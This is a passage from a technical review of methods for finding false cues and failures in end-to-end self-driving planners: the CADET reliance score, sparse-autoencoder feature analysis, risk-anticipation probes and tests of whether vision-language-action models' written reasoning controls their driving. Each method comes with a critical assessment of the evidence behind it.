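3. Measure how much the object's influence varies between environments, such as sun, rain and night. This variation is $\sigma_i$.
4. Combine the three into one score.
5. Set the score to zero if relevance is 0.6 or more, which protects likely hazards. Flag any remaining object that scores above 0.5.

The formula for relevance is:

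$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The path term $\pi_i$ measures how much the object, or its expected movement over the next few moments, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency term $\tau_i$ approaches 1 as the time to collision shrinks, and is 0 for an object not on a collision course. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

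The combined score is:

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

PCR stands for Physics-grounded Causal Reliance, and $\lambda$ weights the variation between environments. CADET also has a lower gate at 0.2. The published formula is the same on both sides of that gate, so the gate mainly defines which objects count as physically irrelevant in the results.

### A test with mailboxes and billboards

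Nobody knows which dependencies in a real planner are false, so Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 synthetic scenes with a mock planner. Its hand-written rules made it brake for vehicles and pedestrians in its path and for vehicles cutting in. The researchers also gave it two shortcuts, which made it brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine.

The table applies the score to the average values for each type of object, leaving out the variation between environments.

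| Object | Number | Influence | Relevance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in path or cutting in | 402 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 | Protected |
| Pedestrian | 153 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0 | Protected |
| Tree | 851 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |
| Mailbox | 204 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 171 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged |

The mailbox scores 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79, well above the threshold. The vehicle has nearly as much influence, but its relevance of 0.78 keeps its score below the threshold. The billboard's average score is also below the threshold because its influence is concentrated in sunny scenes, a third of the total. If it had no influence in the other scenes, its average in the sunny ones would be about 0.75, enough to flag it. An engineer should therefore calculate scores for individual frames, or at least separately for each kind of weather,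 before averaging.

Guo and colleagues scored individual objects and compared CADET with three simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were false cues, and the $F_1$ score weights precision and recall equally.

| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low physical relevance | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
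| Influence that varies with the weather | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The rule based on influence also flagged real hazards, while the rule based on relevance flagged hundreds of trees that the planner ignored. The weather rule missed the mailboxes because their influence was the same in all weather. It also flagged pedestrians, because the mock planner was sensibly more careful around them at night. CADET's $F_1$ stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added errors to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence values.

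However, the test favoured CADET. The mock planner's valid reasons for braking were much the same quantities that CADET uses to judge relevance, and the false cues were mostly static objects away from the road. The score therefore works when its relevance rule is right, but the test did not measure how often the rule is right in real traffic. CADET's $F_1$ also fell from 0.96 for a mock planner that relied heavily on the shortcuts to 0.61 for one that relied on them slightly, and the second planner may be closer to a well-trained policy.

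The variation term did not contribute to these results, because the researchers had no repeated measurements of the same object in different environments. They tested it separately on 2,000 invented objects, some of which looked physically relevant but had an influence that varied between environments. Adding the term raised the share of those objects that CADET caught from 19% to 77%. But the researchers had chosen the objects' values to represent this pattern, so the test mainly confirms that the formula works as intended.

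### A repair that cannot fail its own test

CADET also includes a repair called test-time causal masking, which deletes the flagged objects while the car is driving and plans again without them. The repair doesn't change the planner's weights. It needs one extra run of the planning step, in addition to the runs that measure influence.

To measure whether masking helped, Guo and colleagues disturbed the physically irrelevant objects and recorded how far the plan moved. If $a$ is the original plan, $a'$ the plan after the disturbance and $d$ a normalised distance, the stability score is 1 minus the average distance:

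$$\text{CSI} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[d(a, a')]$$

A score of 1 means that the plan did not change. If the repair has already deleted every object with low relevance, the test deletes those same objects again, so the plan cannot change and the score is a perfect 1.00, whatever the planner has learned. Guo and colleagues recognised this problem and added a test that inserts new objects instead.

| Objects the repair deletes | Share of all objects | Stability, original test | Stability, insertion test | Correct responses to hazards |
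|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| All with a large influence | 38% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| All with low relevance | 67% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Those flagged by CADET | 13% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The last column is the share of tests in which the mock planner responded in the right direction to a change in a real hazard. Deleting every influential object stabilized the plan by making the planner ignore most hazards, which an engineer who looked only at stability would have missed.

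Even on the insertion test, deleting every object with low relevance gave a slightly higher stability score than CADET. But 72% of the objects deleted this way had never influenced the planner, so an engineer could not use the deletions to identify which false cue the planner had learned. CADET flagged 80% of the inserted objects and missed those with too little influence. Guo and colleagues also expect CADET to miss shortcuts that depend on many objects with small individual effects, such as a long row of parked cars.

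### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues audited a real planner, SparseDrive, which detects objects with six cameras. They ran it on 81 frames from a small subset of nuScenes and deleted 4,016 objects one at a time, about 50 per frame. Only the planning step had to run again after each deletion, so the audit took minutes on a single graphics card.

On average, deleting a physically relevant object changed the plan by 0.046, or nearly 5%, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The ratio of about 9.5 to 1 suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right objects. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as deleting a typical relevant one. The researchers concluded that SparseDrive sometimes relies as heavily on an object that cannot affect the car as on one that can.

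The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because it compares a maximum with an average. Each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 small, noisy effects will be well above their average even if none of them is a learned shortcut. Guo and colleagues did not report a noise floor like the one for PlanT 2.0. Reporting one would have helped to distinguish learned shortcuts from noise.

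Normalising the influence can also make CADET flag an object that barely changes the plan. The paper's breakdown lists only 64 relevant objects across the 81 frames, so at least 17 frames had none. In such a frame, the most influential object still gets a normalised influence of 1, however little the plan moved, and CADET flags it unless its relevance is at least 0.5. An engineer could avoid this by requiring a minimum change in metres before flagging anything.

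The audit also cleared the memory that SparseDrive normally carries over from earlier frames, to keep the frames independent. SparseDrive's average displacement error in the audit was 0.89 metres, while *SparseDrive* (2024) reports 0.61 metres on the usual test. The difference may come from the missing memory, the small set of frames or both. SparseDrive also lowers the scores of candidate plans that it expects to cause a collision. Deleting an object could therefore make it choose a different candidate, so a small difference in scores could produce a large change in the plan.

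Masking the flagged objects, which averaged 1.63 per frame, raised stability from 0.887 to 0.896 and displacement error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues take the small change in error as evidence that displacement error does not measure reliance on false cues. Earlier results with nuScenes support that general point, but these figures also fit the simpler explanation that masking achieved very little. Stability rose by only 0.009, and that was on the original test, which favours the repair. Without a closed-loop test, nobody knows whether any of the flagged objects would have caused dangerous driving.

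### Hazards that the relevance rule would miss

The relevance rule can also mistake a real hazard for a false cue. Suppose a stalled car is blocking the lane at night and the detector's confidence is only 0.3. Even if the car fully overlaps the corridor and has a class weight of 1, its relevance is 0.3. If it also has the most influence in the frame, its score is 0.7, and masking would remove it from the planner's input. A van parked beside the lane could be misjudged in a similar way. A careful planner slows down because someone might step out from behind the van, but the van is stationary and outside the corridor, so CADET would flag the planner's caution as a fault.

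These examples are hypothetical, but they show why an engineer should look at each flagged object before suppressing it. They also show why masking objects during driving is riskier than flagging them in an audit. A false alarm during driving hides an object from the planner, rather than just taking up a few minutes of an engineer's time.

People can judge relevance instead. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each 20-second recording from a Waymo dataset and mark every road user that could influence a human driver. To avoid missing any, the researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one person marked it. About 13% of road users met that standard, and 24% of those were marked by only one person, so human judgement is not a precise reference either.

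They then deleted all the other road users and tested models that forecast the path of the recording car. These models resemble planners but do not control anything. The researchers measured error as the average distance between the car's real path and the closest of six forecasts. The deletions raised or lowered this error by 25% to 38% on average. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a few it changed by as much as 8 metres.

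This result may overstate how much the models relied on false cues. Deleting nearly 90% of the traffic produces unusually empty scenes, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may have had little training on them. Some models also seemed to use other vehicles to locate the road, even though they had a map. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change in error fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres.

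*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) criticised the labels for leaving out indirect effects. Roelofs and colleagues had not expected labellers to follow chains of cause and effect. In a queue of five cars, for example, they expected labellers to mark only the nearest. Road users who make no difference individually may also matter together, so deleting them all is not necessarily harmless. Rahimi and colleagues avoided human labels by simulating crowds of pedestrians and rerunning each scene with one pedestrian removed, which gave that pedestrian's true effect.

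They found that forecasting models made errors about ten times smaller for people who had no real effect than for people who did. The models mainly underestimated real influences, especially indirect ones. A model that ignored everyone would also make no errors about irrelevant people, so the small errors alone don't show good judgement. Simulated pedestrians differ greatly from road traffic, but the result suggests that looking only for irrelevant influences could miss the more common fault of underestimating real ones.

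CADET's score does not flag neglected hazards, but an engineer could use its measurements to list objects with high relevance and almost no influence, such as a pedestrian in the corridor whose deletion leaves the plan unchanged. These objects would be candidates for closed-loop tests.

### When the planner has the same information twice

If an input has little influence on the plan, that does not prove the planner ignored the information in it, because the planner may have received the same information in another form. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a planner called DriveInsight whose inputs overlap a good deal in this way. Its cameras and laser scanner produce a top-down map of internal features. The CARLA simulator separately supplies lists of obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs, along with the route, a road map and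 the car's speed.

The researchers set one kind of input at a time to zero and let the planner drive in closed-loop tests. They had randomly hidden some inputs during training, so a missing input differed less from this planner's training data than it would from most planners' data.

| Input removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Driving command, such as "left" | 96.61 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
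| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Top-down features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Route | 20.64 |

Removing the obstacle list lowered the score by less than half a point. Removing the driving command raised it by more than that, so differences of about a point may be chance. Li and colleagues' description of the obstacle list as unimportant to the final plan is true only while the top-down features are available, because those features also show the obstacles. The researchers did not remove the list and the features together, which would have been a better test of how much the planner depends on the obstacles' locations.

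Deleting a single query can have the same problem. By the time an engineer deletes a pedestrian's query, earlier layers may have copied information about the pedestrian into the queries of nearby objects or into the vector for the car itself. The plan may then stay the same even though the planner is responding to the pedestrian. To check this, the engineer can also erase the pedestrian from the camera images and run the whole network again. If the plan changes only then, the pedestrian was influencing it by another route. If the plan still doesn't change, it is much more likely that the planner is neglecting the pedestrian.

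## Searching the network's internal features for faults

Deleting an object shows how much it changes a plan, but not why. A car ahead should make a planner slow down to avoid a collision. If the car also changes the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, the planner is responding partly for the wrong reason, and the total change in the plan won't reveal this. To find such links, engineers examine the activity inside the network. They can break this activity down into features and look for any that affect the wrong output, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the activity that a failure is near.

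### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Each layer of a planner turns a scene into a list of numbers, one per neuron. Finding faults would be easier if each neuron responded to one thing, such as a red light, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the activity $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer as a sum of such patterns:

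$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the pattern, or direction, for feature $j$, and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature in the scene. The number of features $m$ is larger than the number of neurons, but only a few strengths are nonzero in any one scene.

A hypothetical layer with two neurons shows how this could work. Suppose a car ahead gives the values (1, 0), a red light gives (−0.5, 0.87) and a crosswalk gives (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for a red light and a crosswalk, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. The two neurons together distinguish all three features if only one is present. If all three are present with equal strength, the values add up to zero and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only when few features are active at once.

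### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions from recorded activity, without any labels. It processes the activity from each scene in three steps:

1. Encode the activity as one number per feature: $\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$.
2. Keep the $k$ largest numbers and set the rest to zero, along with any that are negative: $\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(\mathbf{h}, k))$.
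3. Rebuild the original activity from the few features that remain: $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to minimize the reconstruction error $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$. After training, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature. The limit of $k$ forces the autoencoder to describe each scene with a few features, which works best if each feature corresponds to something that recurs in many scenes.

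To search a planner for faults, an engineer can use the autoencoder as follows:

1. Choose a layer that the information has to pass through on its way to the output. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used the layer just before the part of the planner that scores candidate paths.
2. Train the autoencoder on activity from that layer, leaving the planner's weights unchanged. Then run the planner on the reconstructed activity to check that it still drives about as well.
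3. Look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and name what they have in common.
4. Measure the feature's effect on each output by replacing its activity with its average over the data.
5. Set the activity of a suspicious feature to zero in every scene and repeat the driving tests.

For the fourth step, if $f_s(\mathbf{z})$ is one of the planner's scores, such as the one for traffic lights, the effect of feature $i$ is the average change:

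$$I_{s,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| f_s(\mathbf{z}) - f_s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\big) \right|\,\right]$$

The notation $i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i$ means that feature $i$ takes its average value and all other features keep their own values. Step 4 is necessary because an active feature does not always support the chosen plan. In one scene, Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active. The planner went straight on, even though the feature had lowered the score of that path.

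### A car ahead that affects the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPAD, that score candidate paths on the NAVSIM benchmark. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, so they could measure which features affected which part. One group of features was active when there was a vehicle ahead and affected every output. Most of those effects make sense. For example, a car ahead limits progress, and the features affected the collision outputs much more strongly when the candidate path would probably hit the car.

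But one of them, feature 58, also affected the output for traffic-light compliance. A car close in front often means a junction or a red light, and Motzkus and Bernhard concluded that GTRS had learned this correlation instead of relying only on the light. They measured the effect by changing the feature, so it isn't just a coincidence in the recordings. However, they used only the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, and they did not show that the link ever caused a wrong decision. GTRS scored 0.999 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance, so the benchmark contained almost no violations to explain. A closed-loop test could settle this by checking whether GTRS runs more red lights when it has no car to follow.

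Removing the rear camera's image did not change the activity of any feature in iPAD, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. Together, these results are strong evidence that iPAD ignores its rear camera. That could be dangerous when the car changes lanes in front of faster traffic, although they did not test this. iPAD may ignore the camera because the benchmark penalises only collisions that are the car's own fault, so training may have done little to reward using the rear view. An engineer could have discovered that the camera was ignored without an autoencoder, by blanking its image and comparing the plans.

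### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard got their main result by setting three features of GTRS to zero throughout the NAVSIM evaluation. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with feature 177 and also had large effects.

| Score (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off |
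|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.496, so the gain over the original planner was 0.069 rather than 0.096. Most of the gain seems to come from staying on the road. EPDMS multiplies its other terms by the drivable-area score, and the rise in that score alone would bring the total from 0.496 to about 0.58.

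It is hard to conclude that these features were faults. The paper does not report choosing them on one set of scenes and testing them on another. If the evaluation scenes influenced the choice, some of the gain may not carry over to new scenes. The paper also lacks a comparison with switching off three random features, which matters because small disturbances to this layer can change the score considerably. With every feature left on, top-k autoencoders of different sizes gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, and one of them beat the untouched planner. The version used for the main result reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the layer's activity and still lowered the score.

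The third problem is that Motzkus and Bernhard did not report what the three features represent. Without that information, engineers cannot state the condition in which GTRS fails, so they cannot design a road scene to test it. The features may encode a false cue, or they may favour fast, ambitious paths. The fall in progress fits the second explanation, as do the paper's examples, in which more moderate paths replace risky ones. An engineer could check this by giving GTRS's progress output less weight until progress also falls to 0.538. If EPDMS then rises to about 0.59, removing the features only made the planner more cautious.

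### Features that reveal the planner's own inputs

Earlier researchers had used similar methods on networks that forecast the movement of road users. *Words in Motion* (2024), for example, changed these forecasts by adjusting internal activity along directions for properties such as speed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applied sparse autoencoders to a small planner called SMTS. The inputs to SMTS are one front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and the route intent (straight, left or right). A single internal vector starts with the motion and the intent, then collects information from the image. SMTS uses this vector to propose 50 paths and choose one.

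The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features on this vector, allowing 24 to be active at a time, and grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. They found four large groups: one was most active on left turns, one on right turns, one in slow or stationary driving straight ahead, and one in fast driving straight ahead. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping had not used the intent.

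This shows that the features are organised in a way people can read, but it is weak evidence of anything deeper, because the intent is one of the inputs to the vector the autoencoder decomposed. Most scenes also had the same intent, straight driving. The accuracies of 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns imply that about 78% to 89% of scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

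To find out how much the features depended on the camera, the researchers ran 9,000 images through SMTS, combining each with all three intents and two motion histories, stationary and moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent or motion | 18.5% |
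| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and motion in combination | 16.9% |

Two-thirds of the variation therefore had nothing to do with the image. Given how planners such as VAD depend on speed, this is a good reason to test whether SMTS makes too little use of its camera image, but it does not establish a fault. Stopped and moving cars need very different plans, so choosing these two histories was bound to give motion a large share. The shares also measure variation in the features, not in the plan, and a small change in one feature can affect the plan more than a large change in another.

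### Turning features up to see what they do

The researchers then steered SMTS, which means changing the strength of one feature and letting the planner continue from there. They increased a feature $z_i$ in steps:

$$z_i' = \max(0,\ z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a typical size of variation in that feature, and $\alpha$ was 0.5, 1 or 2. Some features had consistent effects. For example, turning up feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at $\alpha = 2$.

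To be useful for diagnosis, a feature should also affect driving in a way that matches what it responds to. The researchers edited camera images by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing that feature's activity should make the car brake. The direction was right in 61% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so the response accounted for about 3% of the variation in the effect.

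Names based on typical scenes can mislead in the same way. Feature 137, the strongest one for braking, belonged to the group for fast driving straight ahead. An engineer who switched off a "fast driving" feature to make the car more careful might therefore remove some of its braking instead. A feature's natural association with curved paths predicted the direction of its steering effect only 40% of the time, which the researchers attribute to curvature being numerically sensitive.

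One of the paper's examples comes closer to revealing a fault than any of these averages. Adding a clearly visible stop sign to an image shortened the planned path only slightly. The researchers present this as a limitation of the image-editing method, but SMTS could also have failed to respond properly to the sign. Testing more stop signs at different approach speeds would show whether the problem is general.

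Finally, the researchers used the features to improve the choice among the 50 paths. They trained a small add-on network to predict and correct errors in SMTS's path scores, which reduced the displacement error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. The reduction was 2.74% when the add-on used the layer's raw activity instead, and 2.86% when it used an encoder of the same size that started from random values and learned only this task. The sparse features therefore accounted for less than one percentage point of the reduction, or about a centimetre. The add-on improved the scores without identifying what had been wrong with them. The study included no closed-loop tests.

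### Checking that the features and their names are real

An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer well without finding the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, packed into 100 numbers. When some features were common and others rare, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder all reproduced 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the simple top-k type, which both driving studies used, recovered 43%.

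The missed features were mostly rare ones. This is a serious weakness in a search for driving faults, because a hazard the planner handles badly may well be one that seldom appeared in training. Recording extra scenes with wheelchair users or overturned lorries before training the autoencoder might help, but finding no faults would still be poor evidence that the planner has none.

In real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that were kept partly random. The random versions scored nearly as well for interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90, and slightly better for making targeted changes to the model's output, 0.73 against 0.72. Readable features and successful interventions are therefore not enough on their own to show that an autoencoder has learned the network's actual features. A driving study should repeat its search with a partly random autoencoder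 and check whether it also produces convincing features or a higher driving score.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used stricter checks on policies for robot arms. They named a feature from a fixed list only if the name was true nearly every time the feature was active, and kept the name only if it passed again in separate runs. Random directions, individual neurons and an untrained copy of the network produced no valid names for OpenVLA, one of the policies. Holding a feature at a high value moved OpenVLA's arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 types of motion, while random features barely moved it.

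However, correctly named features did not always lead to a correct diagnosis. In another policy, turning up the feature for movement in one direction moved the arm the opposite way. When a language model used the named features to explain 48 of OpenVLA's failures, it put only 15 in the right category. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to their list of concepts, which did not cover every stage at which a task could fail.

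### Probes that warn of a coming failure

A probe learns from examples which patterns of internal activity come before a failure, much as one of the heatmap monitors learned to predict steering errors, and it doesn't need to give each feature a meaning. Liang, Lou and colleagues built one called the Structured Representation Probe in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). They tested it on three planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, which all keep separate internal vectors for other road users, the car itself and the map.

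The researchers let each planner drive Bench2Drive's 220 routes and recorded its collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labelled a frame as dangerous if a failure followed within two seconds. The probe then works in two steps. It first gives every internal vector $\mathbf{x}_n$ a risk score, using different weights $\mathbf{w}_s$ for each of the three kinds of vector $s$:

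$$\ell_n = \mathbf{w}_s \cdot \mathbf{x}_n + b_s$$

It then combines all $N$ scores into one warning level $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right)\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The exponentials give high scores much more weight than a plain average would. Suppose that 99 vectors score −2 and one, for a cyclist about to cross, scores 6. The average is −1.92, which would give a warning level of 0.13, whereas the probe's formula gives 0.81.

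Liang and colleagues trained the probe on 132 routes, used 44 to choose its settings and tested it on another 44. They compared it with three existing monitors. Temporal consistency, the strongest of the three overall, looks for sudden changes in the planner's recent plans and controls. The other two examine how nearby traffic could affect the current plan. ROC-AUC in the table is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen dangerous frame a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last two columns, the researchers set each monitor to raise an alarm on at most 5% of safe frames. A missed failure counts as zero seconds of warning.

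| Planner | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Failures caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

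The probe was clearly better at telling dangerous frames from safe ones, but it caught significantly more failures only with UniAD. On VAD, one of the traffic-based monitors caught the most, 73.9%. These percentages are based on few failures, because only the first one on each of the 44 test routes counts. When the probe did catch a failure, it gave about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning, out of a possible two.

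A false-alarm rate of 5% of frames means three minutes of alarms in every hour of safe driving. The researchers also set this threshold on the test routes, which a company could not do in advance. In a more realistic test, they kept the threshold from the earlier validation routes and ran the probe on 220 new ones. It caught 69% to 72% of failures, with false alarms on 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it caught 50% to 68% of failures.

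Such a warning comes early enough only if the car can still avoid the failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured this for a robot arm. They returned the simulator to earlier moments of each failed attempt and let the policy try again, to find the point after which it almost never recovered. A sensitive monitor gave a warning before that point in 88% of failures, but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 14% of successful attempts, but gave useful warnings in only 33% of failures. A similar test in a driving simulator could replay the seconds before each crash with the brakes fully on.

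### Whether the warning needs internal activity

The probe had an advantage over the other monitors because it learned from recorded failures, whereas the others, as Liang and colleagues describe them, calculate risk from fixed rules. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same failures but using only information available outside the network. Advani and Hogale (2026) made this comparison for VAD in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. A probe of VAD's internal planning activity predicted large planning errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.868. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal activity gave no statistically clear improvement.

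In these figures, failure means a large displacement error, but the finding held for many other definitions of planning failure, including some based on geometry that the simpler monitor did not receive. The Structured Representation Probe may therefore also rely mostly on information available outside the network. One of Liang and colleagues' own tests also suggests this. When they removed the vectors for the car itself from DriveTransformer's probe, the share of failures caught on the new routes fell from 68% to 41%. Removing the vectors for other road users reduced it only to 63%.

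An alarm also does not identify a fault. The three kinds of vector can show roughly where the warning came from, but Liang and colleagues state that finding the cause would take interventions. Information that a probe can read may not affect the driving. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot policies, probes could recover the relevant information more than 99% of the time, but the problem lay later, in the part of the network that produces actions. The alarms are most useful to engineers for choosing which moments of a long test drive to examine with other methods.

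### A probe for one specific fault

Probes can give a more precise diagnosis if they test for something a good driver must know. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained probes to predict, from a policy's internal activity, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The policies received lists of vehicles and a map instead of camera images. Some had learned by imitation, others by trial and error in a simulator.

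In runs that ended in a collision, the probe's signal for the area around the car became clearly stronger only in the last ten steps, or one second, before impact. At two, three and four seconds it was weak and spread out. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies detect the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it. They also changed the internal prediction for one vehicle, and the policy's planned path, as read by another probe, responded in 36 of 59 cases for an imitation policy and 37 of 58 for a policy trained by trial and error. This suggests that better predictions could lead to safer plans, although the researchers did not test the altered plans by driving them.

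The policies may also have relied on a spurious cue. When the researchers removed all other traffic, which should make driving easier, the policies left the road more often and made less progress. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more data. Like some of the forecasting models in *Causal Agents*, the driving policies may have been using other vehicles to locate the road.

The evidence that late recognition explains the crashes is incomplete, because the researchers compared the seconds before a collision with average driving, not with similar situations in which the policy avoided the other vehicle. If the signal also appears only one second ahead in those situations, late recognition does not explain the crashes. An engineer could test this by stopping a lead car at different distances and comparing the probe's signal between runs that end in a crash and runs that do not.

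## Testing whether written reasoning controls the driving

A vision-language-action model (VLA) writes its reasons in ordinary language, so engineers don't have to work out what they mean, as they do with a network's internal features. For example, it might write that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. If engineers could trust this text, they could search thousands of hours of driving for moments when the model wrote that the road was clear while someone was standing on it. But the text explains the driving only if the car's path depends on it.

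### How the text could influence the path

AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then produces its path as a series of coded movements, much as a language model continues a sentence. Alpamayo's separate action module draws on internal activity from both the images and the text. ORION, another VLA, answers questions about the scene, the important objects and what to do, then condenses everything into one internal vector from which a planner produces the path. The text can influence the path in all three designs, but image information also reaches it, so the model may not need the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other designs in which the text and path come from the same image features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

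The training data are another reason to doubt that the written reasoning controls the driving. Recordings of human driving don't include the driver's reasons, so these must be added later. For *XCoT-VLA* (2026), software worked out from the recorded path what the car had done, and vision-language models then chose the reason that best fitted the scene. A model trained on such examples learns to write a plausible reason for an action, but that reason may differ from the cue it uses to drive.

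### Two standards of faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness concerns only whether a model's outputs fit together. They divide the reasoning into a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, such as "keep lane". With the image $o$ and the path $a$, this gives five pairs to check: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 otherwise, the score for the whole output is:

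$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

One inconsistent pair brings the score to zero.

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the reasoning to be the route by which the image affects the path. Suppose an engineer replaces the decision with a different one, $z_3'$. The path must then follow from the new decision alone:

$$p\big(a \mid do(z_3 = z_3'),\, o\big) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

Here $do$ means the engineer inserted the decision instead of letting the model write it. The right-hand side doesn't include the image, so the image cannot shift the path back towards the original decision. If the engineer changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the path has to turn right.

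A model might plan to stop only because the car is already slowing down, but write that it is stopping for a red light. Its text is behaviourally faithful because it matches the planned stop, but mechanistically unfaithful because the red light did not cause that plan. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

The mechanistic standard is stricter than an engineer needs. "Turn right" does not specify where the kerb is, so a safe planner also has to use the images. For finding faults, it would be enough if changing the stated decision changed the path in the matching direction, and by clearly more than rewording the same decision does.

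### Replacing the reasoning

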